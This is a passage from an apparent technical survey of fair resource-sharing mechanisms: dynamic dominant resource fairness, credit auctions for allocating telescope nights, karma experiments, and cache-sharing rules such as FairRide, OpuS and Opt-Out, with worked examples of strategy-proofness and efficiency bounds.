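When the *k*th of *n* users arrives, the main rule raises the smallest dominant shares first until *k*/*n* of some resource is allocated. The isolation guarantee holds for each user from the moment they arrive. Before the *k*th arrival, the earlier users hold at most (*k* − 1)/*n* of any resource, which leaves enough to give the newcomer a dominant share of 1/*n*. The rule is also strategy-proof if every user needs some of every resource.

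Arriving early can still be an advantage. In an example with three users and three resources, the first user has a dominant share of 1/3 when alone. When the second arrives, the first user's share rises to 4/9 and the second gets the same. The third gets only 1/3, which is what an equal split would give it. If all three had arrived together, each would have had 2/5.

Kash and colleagues prove that an operator cannot always use the full *k*/*n* and also ensure that no user prefers another's allocation. Suppose three users share two resources. The first user needs nine times as large a fraction of one resource as of the other, and the second user needs the reverse. To use two thirds of either resource, the operator must give one of these users at least 3/5 of its dominant resource. If the third user turns out to have the same needs as that user, it can get at most 2/5 and will prefer that user's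 allocation.

A second rule, Cautious LP, avoids this by holding back more resources in the early stages. In simulations with tasks from a Google cluster, the two rules produced nearly the same total of dominant shares. The smallest dominant share was higher under the first rule early on and under Cautious LP near the end. Neither rule covers users who leave and come back. Kash and colleagues say strong impossibility results appear in that case.

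### Equalising totals when needs change

Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, study users whose needs change from period to period. Their rule adds up each user's dominant shares over time and gives priority to the users with the lowest totals. With one resource, this rule is dynamic max-min fairness, which can violate the isolation guarantee. The operator can therefore guarantee each user a fraction α of its entitlement in every period, as in Karma.

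The rule is not strategy-proof for any α, but Fikioris and colleagues bound what a user can gain by lying. With one resource and equal entitlements, lying can multiply a user's total by at most 3/2, the same limit as under Karma. They also construct cases with many users in which the factor approaches √2, about 1.41.

To prove the upper bound, they first show that asking for too much never helps. Now suppose user *i* asks for too little in some periods, and let *R* be the total it would get by asking honestly. The units it gives up may put other users above what they would have received had *i* been honest. These gains, added up over all users, never exceed *R*, because later periods can only move gains from one user to another.

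Now suppose *i* ends up ahead of its honest total by *g*. In the period when it reaches that lead, it gets units that some user *j* would have received if *i* had been honest. The rule favoured *j* under honest reports, so *j*'s total was no higher than *i*'s, and the rule favours *i* after the lie, so *i*'s total is now no higher than *j*'s. User *j* must therefore be at least as far ahead of its honest total as *i* is. Their combined gain is at least 2*g* and at most *R*, so *g* is at most *R*/2.

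With several resources, lying can pay far more. Let $w_i$ be user *i*'s entitlement and $d_{ir}^t$ its relative need for resource *r* in period *t*, defined as before. If everyone needs some of every resource, a lie can multiply user *i*'s total by at most $1+\rho_i$, where

$$\rho_i = \max_{k\ne i,\; r,\; t}\; \frac{w_i\, d_{ir}^t}{w_k\, d_{kr}^t} .$$

In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB, A's relative need for memory is 1 and B's is 1/6, so ρ is 6 for A and the bound is a factor of 7. For B, ρ is 2 and the bound is a factor of 3. When A gives up some memory, B may be able to raise its dominant share by six times the drop in A's. B is then far ahead, and the rule compensates A later.

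The bound is tight. Fikioris and colleagues illustrate this with a single resource and tasks whose sizes change. Suppose 1 unit is available in the first period, when each of A's tasks needs 1 unit and each of B's needs 0.1. In the second period, 0.1 units are available, and each of A's tasks needs 0.01 units and each of B's needs 1. If A is honest, each user runs 0.91 tasks in the first period and 0.10 in the second. If A requests nothing in the first period, B runs ten tasks. A is then so far behind that it gets everything in the second period and also runs ten tasks, nearly ten times its honest total.

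As under Karma, such a lie requires knowing everyone's future needs, and a wrong guess can leave the liar worse off. But if some users don't need every resource, the possible gain can grow in proportion to the number of resources, and users can also gain by asking for too much.

### Comparisons with an equal split in practice

Zahedi and Freeman's simulations counted the users who did worse than they would have alone, but covered only one resource. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Multi-User Spark Workloads with Dynamic Scheduling* (2025) counts fairness violations on a cluster running Spark, a system for processing large datasets, but its benchmark appears to be another sharing rule rather than a private share. In one scenario, there were 141 violations in 368 cases under the Fair scheduler and 58 under the proposed scheduler. In another, there were 95 and 94 in 240 cases. These figures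 therefore do not show how many users would have been better off alone.

Jiang, El Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand*, compare how users fare with how they would fare under an equal split. They trained a neural network to allocate resources to users arriving in sequence, using records from Alibaba and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unlike the rules of Kash and colleagues, the network can leave users worse off than an equal split would. Training penalises only the average shortfall, which does not distinguish small losses for many users from large losses for a few. The network achieved substantially higher utility than those rules at similar levels of fairness, but versions with smaller shortfalls tended to have lower utility.

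Without any guarantee, sharing can cause some users severe losses. *Idiosyncrasies of Programmable Caching Engines* (2026) describes a test in which tenants sharing a memory cache started with 25 per cent each. The software then moved memory to where it seemed most useful, leaving some tenants with so little that their throughput fell below what the equal split had given them.

Users may also care more about when their jobs finish than about their share at each moment. *Justitia* (2025), a scheduler for AI agents, measures a job's running time in the shared cluster against its time on a private 1/*N* of it. Suppose two users each have a job that would occupy the whole cluster for ten hours. Both jobs would finish after twenty hours if the users shared the cluster equally or had private halves. If the jobs run one after the other, the first finishes after ten hours. The second user gets nothing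 for those ten hours, but the second job still finishes after twenty.

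## One instrument that a single user can hold at a time

Users of a cluster can all hold some processors and memory at once, but a telescope can point in only one direction. Laboratories that share a telescope can therefore divide only its time, and the fixed partition is a rota. With ten laboratories and equal entitlements, each gets every tenth night. A better rule would give each night to a laboratory that badly needs it, but only the laboratories know how much they need it.

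The standard model has *T* rounds, which here are nights. At the start of each night, every laboratory learns how much it values the telescope that night. This value is private and random, and does not depend on the laboratory's values on other nights or on anyone else's values. A laboratory's payoff is the sum of its values for the nights it gets the telescope. No money changes hands, so there is no common unit for comparing one laboratory's values with another's.

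### Ideal utility and its ceiling

A laboratory with an entitlement of α cannot reasonably expect more than its favourite fraction α of the nights. Its ideal utility is what those nights would be worth to it, averaged over all nights:

$$v_i^* = \max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}[V_i\,\rho(V_i)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\rho(V_i)] \le \alpha_i ,$$

where $\rho(v)$ is the probability of getting a night worth *v*. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α is 0.1, the best tenth of nights are worth 0.95 on average, so the ideal utility is 0.095 per night. A rota would give 0.05.

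A strategy is λ-robust if a laboratory that uses it gets an average of at least $\lambda v_i^*$ per night, even if all the others collude to harm that laboratory. This is a fixed-strategy guarantee, measured against ideal utility instead of the partition payoff. Every equilibrium therefore also gives the laboratory at least $\lambda v_i^*$.

No rule can give every laboratory its full ideal utility. Suppose each of ten laboratories values a random tenth of the nights at 1 and the rest at 0. Their ideal utilities are 0.1 each per night, or 1 in total. But on 35 per cent of nights (0.9 to the tenth power) nobody wants the telescope, so the payoffs cannot total more than 0.65 per night. Some laboratory must therefore get at most 65 per cent of its ideal utility, even if the operator knows every value in advance. With *n* laboratories the limit is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which falls towards 1 − 1/*e*,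 or about 0.632, as *n* grows. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding limit for unequal entitlements, $1-\prod_j(1-\alpha_j)$.

These all-or-nothing values are also the hardest to protect. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, show that a strategy that is λ-robust for them works for any other values too. To use it, the laboratory treats the best fraction α of its nights as worth 1 and all others as worth 0. It then wins at least a fraction λ of those best nights. Its rivals cannot tell which of them matter most to it, so the ones it wins are worth as much on average as the ones it loses.

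### Two ways to secure half

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved the first robust guarantee in 2021, for an auction in which laboratories bid credits. Each laboratory starts with α*T* credits. Every night the highest bidder gets the telescope and pays its bid, and nobody else pays.

A laboratory can secure half its ideal utility by bidding 2 credits on each of its best nights. There are about α*T* of these, so it has one credit for each. If it runs out of credits, it has won α*T*/2 of its best nights, which is half of them. If it does not run out, a rival must have bid at least 2 credits on each best night it lost. The rivals together have fewer than *T* credits, so they can block it on fewer than half the nights, and they must choose those nights without knowing when the laboratory wants the telescope.

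No other fixed bid does better than 2. A laboratory that bids more can afford fewer nights, while one that bids 1.5 lets its rivals outbid it on nearly two thirds of nights.

The second way to secure half needs no bids. It applies dynamic max-min fairness to nights, giving each night to the requesting laboratory that has won the fewest so far relative to its entitlement. Lin and colleagues credit the guarantee to Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos.

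A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Suppose a laboratory asks on its best nights and wins *W* of them in total. Let *B* be the number of nights on which some rival asks and has priority over it. A rival has priority only while its own wins are no higher relative to its entitlement, so, apart from rounding, *B* is at most (1 − α)*W*/α. The laboratory gets the telescope whenever it asks on one of the other nights, so on average *W* = α(*T* − *B*). Together these give

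$$W \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha T}{2-\alpha},$$

which is more than half of α*T*.

### Random bids

In the credit auction, rivals can block a fixed bid without spending many credits because they know exactly what they have to beat. Lin and colleagues' *Online Resource Sharing* raises the guarantee to 2 − √2, about 0.59, by having the laboratory bid a random amount between 0 and a maximum *m* on each of its best nights.

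Suppose its entitlement is small, so that its rivals have about one credit per night between them. If they bid *b* every night, with *b* at least 1, their credits last for a fraction 1/*b* of the nights. During that time the laboratory loses a request with probability *b*/*m*. Overall it loses a fraction

$$\frac1b\cdot\frac bm = \frac1m$$

of its requests, whatever *b* is. Rivals who bid more win more often but run out proportionally sooner.

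With a higher maximum, the laboratory therefore loses fewer requests but spends more credits. If its rivals bid 1 every night, it spends (*m* − 1/*m*)/2 credits per request on average, and it has only one credit per request to spend. The highest maximum this budget allows is *m* = 1 + √2, at which the laboratory loses 41 per cent of its requests.

Lin and colleagues also prove that no other bid distribution can secure more than 60 per cent if the laboratory uses the same one every night. In their simulations of 2 to 30 laboratories with all-or-nothing values, each laboratory got about half of its ideal utility when all bid 2, and close to the theoretical maximum when all bid at random.

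### Charging more when more laboratories ask

Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, passed 0.6 by taking away the choice of bid. Each laboratory again starts with α*T* credits, but each night it can only ask for the telescope or not ask. If *k* laboratories ask, the rule picks one of them at random and charges it

$$\frac83\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

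credits. A laboratory that asks alone pays 1.33 credits. The winner pays 1.78 if two ask and 2 if three ask, and never as much as 2.67. A laboratory with no credits left cannot ask. The robust strategy is to ask on one's best fraction α of nights, and it secures 0.625 of ideal utility.

The fraction *k*/(*k* + 1) is the average of the highest of *k* random bids between 0 and 1. So the rule resembles an auction in which everyone must bid at random, which keeps rivals from picking the most harmful bid.

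The same fraction is the probability that a laboratory loses when *k* rivals ask along with it, so the cost of blocking the laboratory does not depend on how many rivals join in. Let *c* = 8/3, let $x_k$ be the fraction of nights on which *k* rivals ask, and assume again that the laboratory's entitlement is small. The proof has two cases.

In the first case, the laboratory does not run out of credits, and it loses a fraction $\sum_k x_k\,k/(k+1)$ of its requests. Its rivals pay *c* times this fraction in credits per night, and they have only about one credit per night. The laboratory therefore loses at most 1/*c* = 3/8 of its requests and wins at least 5/8.

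In the second case, it does run out. When *k* rivals ask, a request by the laboratory succeeds with probability 1/(*k* + 1) and costs *c*/(*k* + 2) credits on average. With one credit per best night, the fraction of its best nights that it wins is

$$\frac{\sum_k x_k/(k+1)}{c\,\sum_k x_k/(k+2)} .$$

Rivals can lower this by asking more often, which raises the price of each win, but their own credits limit how often they can ask. Lin and colleagues show that in the worst case, either no rival asks on a given night or a fixed number *k* of them do. The fraction won is then at least (2*k* + 3)/(*c*(*k* + 2)). This bound is smallest at *k* = 1, where it equals 5/(3*c*), or 5/8 again.

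At the worst point, both sides use up their credits exactly. One rival asks on three quarters of nights and pays 4/3 credits each time, an average of one credit per night. The laboratory wins every request on the other nights and half of its contested ones, so it wins 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 of its requests. It pays 4/3 credits for each uncontested win and 16/9 for each contested one, an average of one credit per request.

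A larger *c* would make blocking more expensive but exhaust the laboratory's credits sooner. Lin and colleagues choose *c* = 8/3 because the two cases then give the same guarantee, with 1 − 1/*c* = 5/(3*c*). They also searched numerically for better payments and found none that would guarantee more than 0.625 to a laboratory using this strategy.

### Compared with a rota

A high fraction of ideal utility is not an isolation guarantee. The comparison with a rota is a derivation from the definitions above, not a result in the papers. A rota gives a laboratory α times the average value of a night. With ten laboratories, the payoffs per night are:

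| What the telescope is worth | Rota | Ideal utility | Guaranteed (0.625 of ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every night | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| 1 on a random half of nights | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| 1 on a random tenth of nights | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

The laboratory in the first row is guaranteed less than two thirds of what the rota would give it, while the one in the last row is guaranteed more than six times what the rota would give it. (For ten laboratories, the proof gives 0.634 instead of 0.625, which changes little.) A laboratory is guaranteed less than it would get from the rota whenever its best tenth of nights are worth less than 1.6 times its average night.

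Ideal utility is never less than the rota payoff, so the rule provides a partial isolation guarantee of 5/8. A laboratory whose needs hardly vary risks losing the other 3/8 and has little to gain from choosing its nights.

### Bids that adapt to the credits left

The limit of 0.6 on the credit auction applies only to laboratories that bid the same way every night. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, lets the bid depend on how many rounds and credits remain.

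Under Csóka's formula, a laboratory that values every night equally bids the total credits that all laboratories have left, divided by the number of nights left. Suppose there are 100 nights and 100 credits, of which the laboratory has 10. It bids 1. If it wins, it has 9 of the remaining 99 credits, enough for 9 of the remaining 99 nights at 1 credit each. If a rival wins with a bid of 3, the laboratory has 10 of the remaining 97 credits, a larger fraction than before. Its number of wins so far, plus its fraction of the remaining credits times the nights left, never falls. Whatever the other laboratories do, it therefore gets its 10 nights, or misses at most one through rounding at the end.

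In general, Csóka proves that a laboratory can secure an amount called its fair floor, less an error that becomes negligible per night as *T* grows. With *n* equal entitlements, the fair floor per night is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)\big],$$

where the $V_k$ are independent draws from the laboratory's own distribution of values. This is what it would get if it shared the telescope with *n* − 1 copies of itself and each night went to the one that valued it most. For the four laboratories in the table, the fair floors are 0.1, 0.091, 0.0999 and 0.065.

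The highest of several draws is on average at least as large as a single draw, so the fair floor is never below the rota payoff, even when entitlements are unequal. The credit auction therefore gives laboratories that adapt their bids a full isolation guarantee over a long enough period. A bound in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) implies that the fair floor is also always at least 1 − 1/*e* of ideal utility, so adaptive bidding reaches the ceiling that the fixed strategies only approached.

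The period may need to be very long. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proof shows that the error is at most 72 times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T*. With ten laboratories, the proven payoff exceeds the rota payoff only after about 18,300 nights, or 50 years. The true error may be much smaller.

Csóka's proof treats all the rivals as a single opponent who holds their combined credits. This works because the winner pays its own bid, so rivals who collude waste nothing by competing with each other. The proof also requires a laboratory's values to be independent from night to night, so the model does not cover a laboratory that needs a run of consecutive nights.

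### Why safe play may not last

A strategy can be robust without being the best reply when others use it too. Under the competitive subsidy rule, suppose *n* laboratories have equal entitlements and all ask on their best 1/*n* of nights. With a hundred laboratories, each request costs only 0.98 credits on average, so about 2 per cent of everyone's credits go unused. A laboratory that also has some use for its other nights would do better to ask more often. (Lin and colleagues state that this happens with three or more laboratories, but by their own formula it takes at least twelve.)

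They fix this by setting the constant *c* so that requests cost exactly one credit on average when everyone plays safe. With many laboratories, *c* is then close to *e*, about 2.72. A laboratory that asks more often now uses up its credits on less valuable nights. It also makes requests cheaper for its rivals, because when *k* laboratories ask, each pays *c*/(*k* + 1) on average.

A laboratory could still gain by asking less often. If it needs the telescope on only half of its allotted nights, it could make no request on the others, and its rivals would then pay more and run out sooner. The revised rule therefore makes requests on behalf of any laboratory that falls too far behind its quota of requests. Under this rule the safe strategy is an approximate equilibrium, in which the gain from deviating vanishes as *T* grows. In equilibrium everyone gets at least 1 − 1/*e* of their ideal utility.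 The robust guarantee drops slightly, from 0.625 to about 0.61.

The mechanism in *Robust Equilibria* instead charges one credit for every request, whether or not it succeeds. A laboratory then cannot affect how fast its rivals spend, so its best reply to safe play is to ask on the nights it values most. Suppose two laboratories have entitlements of 0.1 and 0.9. If both ask, the smaller one gets the telescope with probability 0.9. Each then gets 91 per cent of the nights it asks for, the highest fraction that any rule could secure for both. The larger laboratory loses few nights to the smaller one because most of its requests are uncontested.

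With more laboratories, the equilibrium still gives everyone the highest possible fraction of ideal utility, but the robust guarantee is only slightly above one half. If a laboratory's rivals collude so that one of them asks for the instrument on nearly every night, the laboratory may win only about half of its contested requests.

No such repair is known for the rule that favours the laboratory that has won least. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Onyeze and colleagues that, even with two laboratories, this rule has no equilibrium in which each laboratory asks for the instrument whenever the value of using it exceeds some fixed threshold.

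### How much better everyone could do

Csóka's 2026 paper shows that, in every equilibrium of the credit auction, no way of allocating the item could give *every* party more than 1.283 times its equilibrium payoff. The winner pays its own bid in credits, which then disappear. The bound applies when there is a single item per round, values are independent across parties and rounds, and the number of rounds grows without limit.

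Csóka calls this a Pareto price of anarchy. It does not limit the loss in total utility, and another allocation might give some parties far more than 1.283 times as much.

The proof combines two results. First, every equilibrium gives each party at least its fair floor, since the party could switch to the adaptive strategy. Second, Csóka's 2025 paper proves that no allocation rule can give everyone more than 1.283 times their fair floor, or 1.147 times if the rule must also keep each party to its entitlement of rounds on average.

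Suppose two laboratories have equal entitlements. The first values every night at 1, and the second values a random 40 per cent of nights at 1. Their fair floors are 0.5 and 0.32. Giving the second laboratory every night it wants and the first the rest would yield 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, at least 20 per cent above each floor. An equilibrium may also give both laboratories more than their fair floors.

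### People bidding with karma

Under all these rules, credits run out by a known last round. A system with no planned end can instead redistribute the credits that winners spend among the users. American food banks already bid for donated food in this way, and the spent credits go back to all of them at the end of each day. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, propose the same for priority lanes on motorways. They call the credits karma, a name shared with the computing system described earlier, in which users do not bid.

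In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested how ordinary people use such credits. They recruited 400 participants online and divided them into 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and played 50 rounds. In each round, participants were paired randomly and anonymously, and each saw only their own urgency and credits. The higher bidder won points equal to their urgency and gave up the credits they had bid. These credits were then divided equally among the whole group, except that nobody could hold more than 18.

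The experimenters varied two things:

- **Urgency.** For half the groups it was 5 in half of the rounds, and for the others 9 in a quarter of the rounds. It was otherwise 1, so the average was 3 in both cases.
- **Bids.** Some groups could bid any whole number of credits they held, while others chose between two levels.

The benchmark was random allocation, which ignores urgency, as a rota does, and yields an average of 75 points per person. Always serving the more urgent of the two would yield 100 points when high urgency is frequent and 112.5 when it is rare.

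About 90 per cent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The total gain was smaller than equilibrium play would have produced, mainly because people bid too much when their urgency was low. Participants whose bids were on average about one credit from the equilibrium bid did nearly as well as the theory predicts, and those who were off by up to three or four credits still gained.

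The four versions did not differ significantly, and there was only weak evidence in favour of combining rare high urgency with two bid levels. An earlier version of the paper, by Elokda, Nax and colleagues (2024), had described that combination as particularly effective. Participants were anonymous and met at random, so they had little chance to collude. The experiment therefore tested ordinary play rather than the worst case that robust strategies are meant for.

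## A memory cache whose files several users read

A memory cache keeps copies of files in fast memory, so that programs don't have to fetch them from a slower disk. One copy can serve everyone who reads the file. *OpuS* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 30 per cent of files in one production storage cluster had at least two users. Under a fixed partition, each of those users needs a separate copy in its own part of the cache. A shared copy leaves room for other files, so users can gain from sharing even if they are all busy all the time. However, a user can let others use their shares of the cache to store a file and then read it anyway, which economists call free-riding.

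### Splitting the cost of a common file

*FairRide* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2016) studies how to divide such a cache. Suppose the cache has room for two files of equal size, and two users have equal entitlements. Both read file A 10 times a second, and each also reads a private file 5 times a second. A user's payoff is its number of hits, the reads per second that the cache can serve. If half of a file is in the cache, half of the reads of that file are hits.

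Under the fixed partition, each user keeps A in its own half and gets 10 hits. The cache then contains two copies of A and nothing else.

Max-min fairness gives each user a budget of cache space equal to its entitlement, here enough for one file. Users fill their budgets with the files they read most, and those who want the same file contribute equal shares of the space it needs. If both users are honest, each contributes half the space for A and uses the rest of its budget to cache half of its private file, which gives it 12.5 hits.

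If user 2 pretends to read its private file 10 times a second and A only 5 times, its whole share of the cache goes to the private file, and user 1 has to use its own share to hold all of A. User 2 can then read A without using any of its share, and gets 15 hits while user 1 gets 10.

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partition | 10 | 10 |
| Max-min fairness, both honest | 12.5 | 12.5 |
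| Max-min fairness, user 2 pretends | 10 | 15 |
| Max-min fairness, both pretend | 5 | 5 |

User 1 still gets what a private half of the cache would give it. The same holds for any honest user, because its budget equals its private share and no file uses more of that budget than the file's full size. Honesty is therefore a fixed-strategy guarantee, but it is not always the best reply. If each user can only be honest or pretend, the pure equilibria are the two cases in which exactly one of them pretends. If both pretend, neither puts any budget toward A, and each gets half of its fixed-partition payoff.

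*ROBUS* (2015), an earlier system for sharing caches, sets strategy-proofness aside because the system observes users' actual queries. But users can send queries they have no use for. Friedman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2019), in *Fair and Efficient Memory Sharing*, point out that users can even make a file look less important to them by reading their other files more often than they need to.

### Why no rule has all three properties

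When each unit serves only one user, max-min fairness can provide the isolation guarantee and be strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. Pu and colleagues prove that no rule can have all three properties for a cache with files that several users read. The two-user example shows why.

Suppose a rule has all three properties and both users are honest. Efficiency requires all of A to be in the cache, because if part of A were missing, the rule could replace some of a private file with it. For each unit of space replaced, the private file's owner would lose 5 hits but gain 10, and the other user would gain 10. Caching A leaves room for one more file, so at least one user, say user 2, has no more than half of its private file in the cache and gets at most 12.5 hits.

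Now suppose user 2 claims to read its private file 10 times a second and A once. Judging by these reports, its own half of the cache would give it 10 hits. If the rule caches a fraction *c* of the private file, the isolation guarantee requires

$$1 + 10c \ge 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \ge 0.9 .$$

An efficient rule must again put all of A in the cache, because both users claim to read it and user 1 prefers it to its private file. The rule also can't block user 2 from reading A, because that would reduce user 2's hits without helping anyone. User 2 therefore actually gets at least 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 hits, so it gains by lying and the rule is not strategy-proof.

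A rule for sharing the cache can have any two of the three properties. The fixed partition provides isolation and is strategy-proof. A rule that lets one user fill the cache as it likes, and lets the others choose only what goes in any space left over, is strategy-proof and efficient. A rule that starts from the partition and makes every change that helps someone and hurts nobody is efficient and provides isolation.

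### Blocking users who do not pay

Pu and colleagues keep the isolation guarantee, aim for strategy-proofness and give up some efficiency. They show that the only way to have the first two, other than by isolating users, is to block them from some files that are already in the cache. Their rule, FairRide, divides the cache as max-min fairness does. If *n* users pay for a file, anyone else who reads it is blocked with probability

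$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

and has to wait as long as if the file were on disk.

In the example, when user 2 pretends, A takes up only user 1's share of the cache, so *n* is 1 and user 2 is blocked half the time. User 2 then gets 5 hits from its private file and 5 from A, for a total of 10, compared with 12.5 if it were honest. If user 1 pretends too, user 2 gets 10 hits by being honest and 5 by pretending. Honesty is now better in both cases, and nobody is blocked when both users are honest.

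The blocking probability comes from comparing the cache space a user gives up with the hits it gains. Suppose *n* others already share the space for a whole file that a user reads *p* times a second. Joining them takes 1/(*n* + 1) of the file's size from the user's share of the cache, and ending the blocking gains the user *p*/(*n* + 1) hits a second. The gain per unit of space is therefore *p*, however many others share the file, so the user should choose files in its true order of preference.

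To avoid unnecessary disk reads, the system makes a free-rider wait on every read for the average time that blocking would have added, instead of blocking reads at random. If a disk read takes 10 milliseconds and the blocking probability is one half, each of the free-rider's reads is delayed by 5 milliseconds.

Pu and colleagues built FairRide into a popular in-memory storage system. In their tests, FairRide came within 4 per cent of the best overall efficiency and reduced running times 2.6 times as much as isolated caches did. When users cheated, it outperformed max-min fairness by at least 27 per cent.

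FairRide can be inefficient even when it blocks no one. Suppose each user reads its private file 10 times a second and file A 8 times a second. Each then uses its whole budget to cache its private file and gets 10 hits a second. Caching all of A and half of each private file would give each user 13. Yu and colleagues list max-min fairness as Pareto efficient, but the rule they describe has the same fault, because users choose files by how much they want them and ignore how much cache space they would save by sharing.

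### A lie that blocking does not stop

Yu and colleagues found a case in which lying to FairRide pays. Four users share a cache that holds two files, so each has a budget of half a file. User 1 reads only file X. User 2 makes 55 per cent of its reads from Y and 45 per cent from X. Users 3 and 4 each make 55 per cent from Y and 45 per cent from Z. If user 2 pretends to prefer X, the fractions of reads that are hits change as follows:

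| | Own quarter of the cache | All honest | User 2 pretends |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| User 2 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Users 3 and 4 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, users 2, 3 and 4 each use part of their cache share to hold a third of Y. User 2 has room left for a sixth of a file, which it uses for X. If user 2 pretends not to want Y, it uses its whole share for X and leaves Y to users 3 and 4, who then have no room for any of Z. User 2 is blocked from Y a third of the time but has full access to X.

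The cost-benefit argument fails here because it depends on other users' budgets covering the whole file anyway. They would cover all of Y, but user 1's budget covers only half of X. User 2's contribution to X therefore ends the blocking on that half and also brings the other half into the cache. Per unit of budget, X is worth 0.675 to user 2 and Y only 0.55.

Yu and colleagues prove that no other blocking probability based on the number of payers would make FairRide strategy-proof. The impossibility theorem is unaffected, because its proof does not rely on FairRide. This lie does not break the isolation guarantee either, because users 3 and 4 still get about twice as many hits as they would from their own quarters of the cache.

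### Charging users for the harm they cause

In Yu and colleagues' own rule, OpuS, the amount of blocking depends on how much a user's presence costs the others. OpuS first finds the proportionally fair allocation $a^*$, which maximises the product of the users' hits. It then works out what the allocation would be without user *i*, written $a^*_{-i}$. User *i* keeps only a fraction

$$\prod_{k\ne i}\frac{U_k(a^*)}{U_k(a^*_{-i})}$$

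of its hits, where $U_k$ is user *k*'s number of hits before blocking. If this would leave anyone with less than a private share would provide, OpuS abandons sharing and isolates everyone.

In the two-user example, the proportionally fair allocation caches all of A and half of each private file, which gives each user 12.5 hits. Without user 2, user 1 would have 15. User 2 therefore keeps 12.5/15 of its hits, or 10.4. User 1 also keeps 10.4, by the same calculation. If user 2 pretends as before, both its files are in the cache, but user 1 drops to 10 hits. User 2 then keeps two thirds of its 15 hits, or 10, which is fewer than the 10.4 it keeps without pretending.

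This charge also applies to honest users, whereas FairRide would give each of them 12.5 hits a second. If they read A only 8 times a second and their private files 10 times, the charge would reduce each user's hits from 13 a second to 9.4. That is less than the 10 each would get from a private half of the cache, so OpuS would isolate them.

The waste is deliberate. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) had already shown how withholding part of a resource can replace money as an incentive for honesty. Economists call this withholding "money burning".

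In a test by Yu and colleagues, OpuS withheld less than 3 per cent of a user's hits more than half the time. Twenty users queried 60 datasets from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries, on a ten-machine cluster with 5 GB of cache. On average, 90.3 per cent of reads were hits under OpuS, 77.4 per cent under FairRide and 36.8 per cent with isolated caches, with delayed reads counted as partial misses. In simulations with 50 to 150 users, OpuS came within 7 per cent of the highest possible hit rate. The researchers had no production traces, so they generated each user's preferences from a standard formula and kept them constant.

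Yu and colleagues call OpuS strategy-proof, but by a weaker definition than usual. Under OpuS, a user can sometimes gain by lying, if the lie makes sharing possible where honest reports would have led to isolation. Yu and colleagues accept such lies because they harm no other user. Friedman and colleagues object that the definition covers only one lie at a time, and that some users can end up worse off in the equilibria that result when everyone can lie.

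### How much honesty costs

Friedman and colleagues require strategy-proofness in the full sense and ask how efficient a rule can then be. In their model, *n* users share a cache of *n* blocks. Each user has a private file, worth 1 per block to that user, and there is one large public file, worth $v_i$ per block to user *i*. With one block of cache to themselves, user *i* would get the larger of 1 and $v_i$.

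Suppose two users value the public file at 0.75 per block. If each fills its block with its private file, each gets 1. If they fill both blocks with different parts of the public file, each gets 1.5. But if one switches back to its private file, it gets 1.75 and leaves the other with 0.75. The cooperative user now loses more from free-riding than it gained from sharing, because it values its private file more than the part of the public file in its own block.

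A rule is 80 per cent efficient in this model if no allocation could make *every* user more than 1.25 times as well off as the rule does. Csóka's bound for the credit auction uses the same measure. A rule that isolates the users but lets everyone read any cached part of the public file is only 1/*n* efficient in the worst case.

Blocking everyone from the same part of the cache does not help. Friedman and colleagues prove that, with two users, such a rule cannot exceed 50 per cent if it is strategy-proof, treats users alike and guarantees isolation. This limit falls towards zero as the number of users grows. Rules that block some users but not others can do much better, though even with two users none can reach 91 per cent.

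Their rule for any number of users, Opt-Out, starts by filling the cache with the public file. If a user prefers one block of its private file to the entire current public file, that user gets the private block and loses access to the public file, which shrinks by one block. The rule repeats this until nobody else wants to leave.

Suppose three users value the public file at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 per block. Three blocks are worth only 0.6 to the third user, less than the 1 it would get from a private block, so it leaves. The remaining two blocks are worth 1.6 and 1.2 to the others, who stay. All three users therefore get at least 1. A user that stays cannot affect how many of the others leave, so it only chooses between its private block and what remains of the public file. An honest report always gets it the better of the two. In the earlier example, Opt-Out gives both users the full 1.5 without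 blocking anyone, because a user that left would get only 1.

Opt-Out is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 per cent, efficient with any number of users. It is least efficient when users leave one after another, each with only a slight preference for leaving. If two users value the public file at 1 and 1/2, both leave and each gets 1. Filling 4/3 blocks with the public file and 2/3 with the second user's private file would have given each user 4/3, so Opt-Out is 75 per cent efficient in this example.

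For two users, a rule called Buy-In raises the worst case to 83 per cent. It gradually exchanges private blocks for public ones as the users' reported values rise. With values of 0.75, however, it gives each user about 1.26, less than the 1.5 under Opt-Out.

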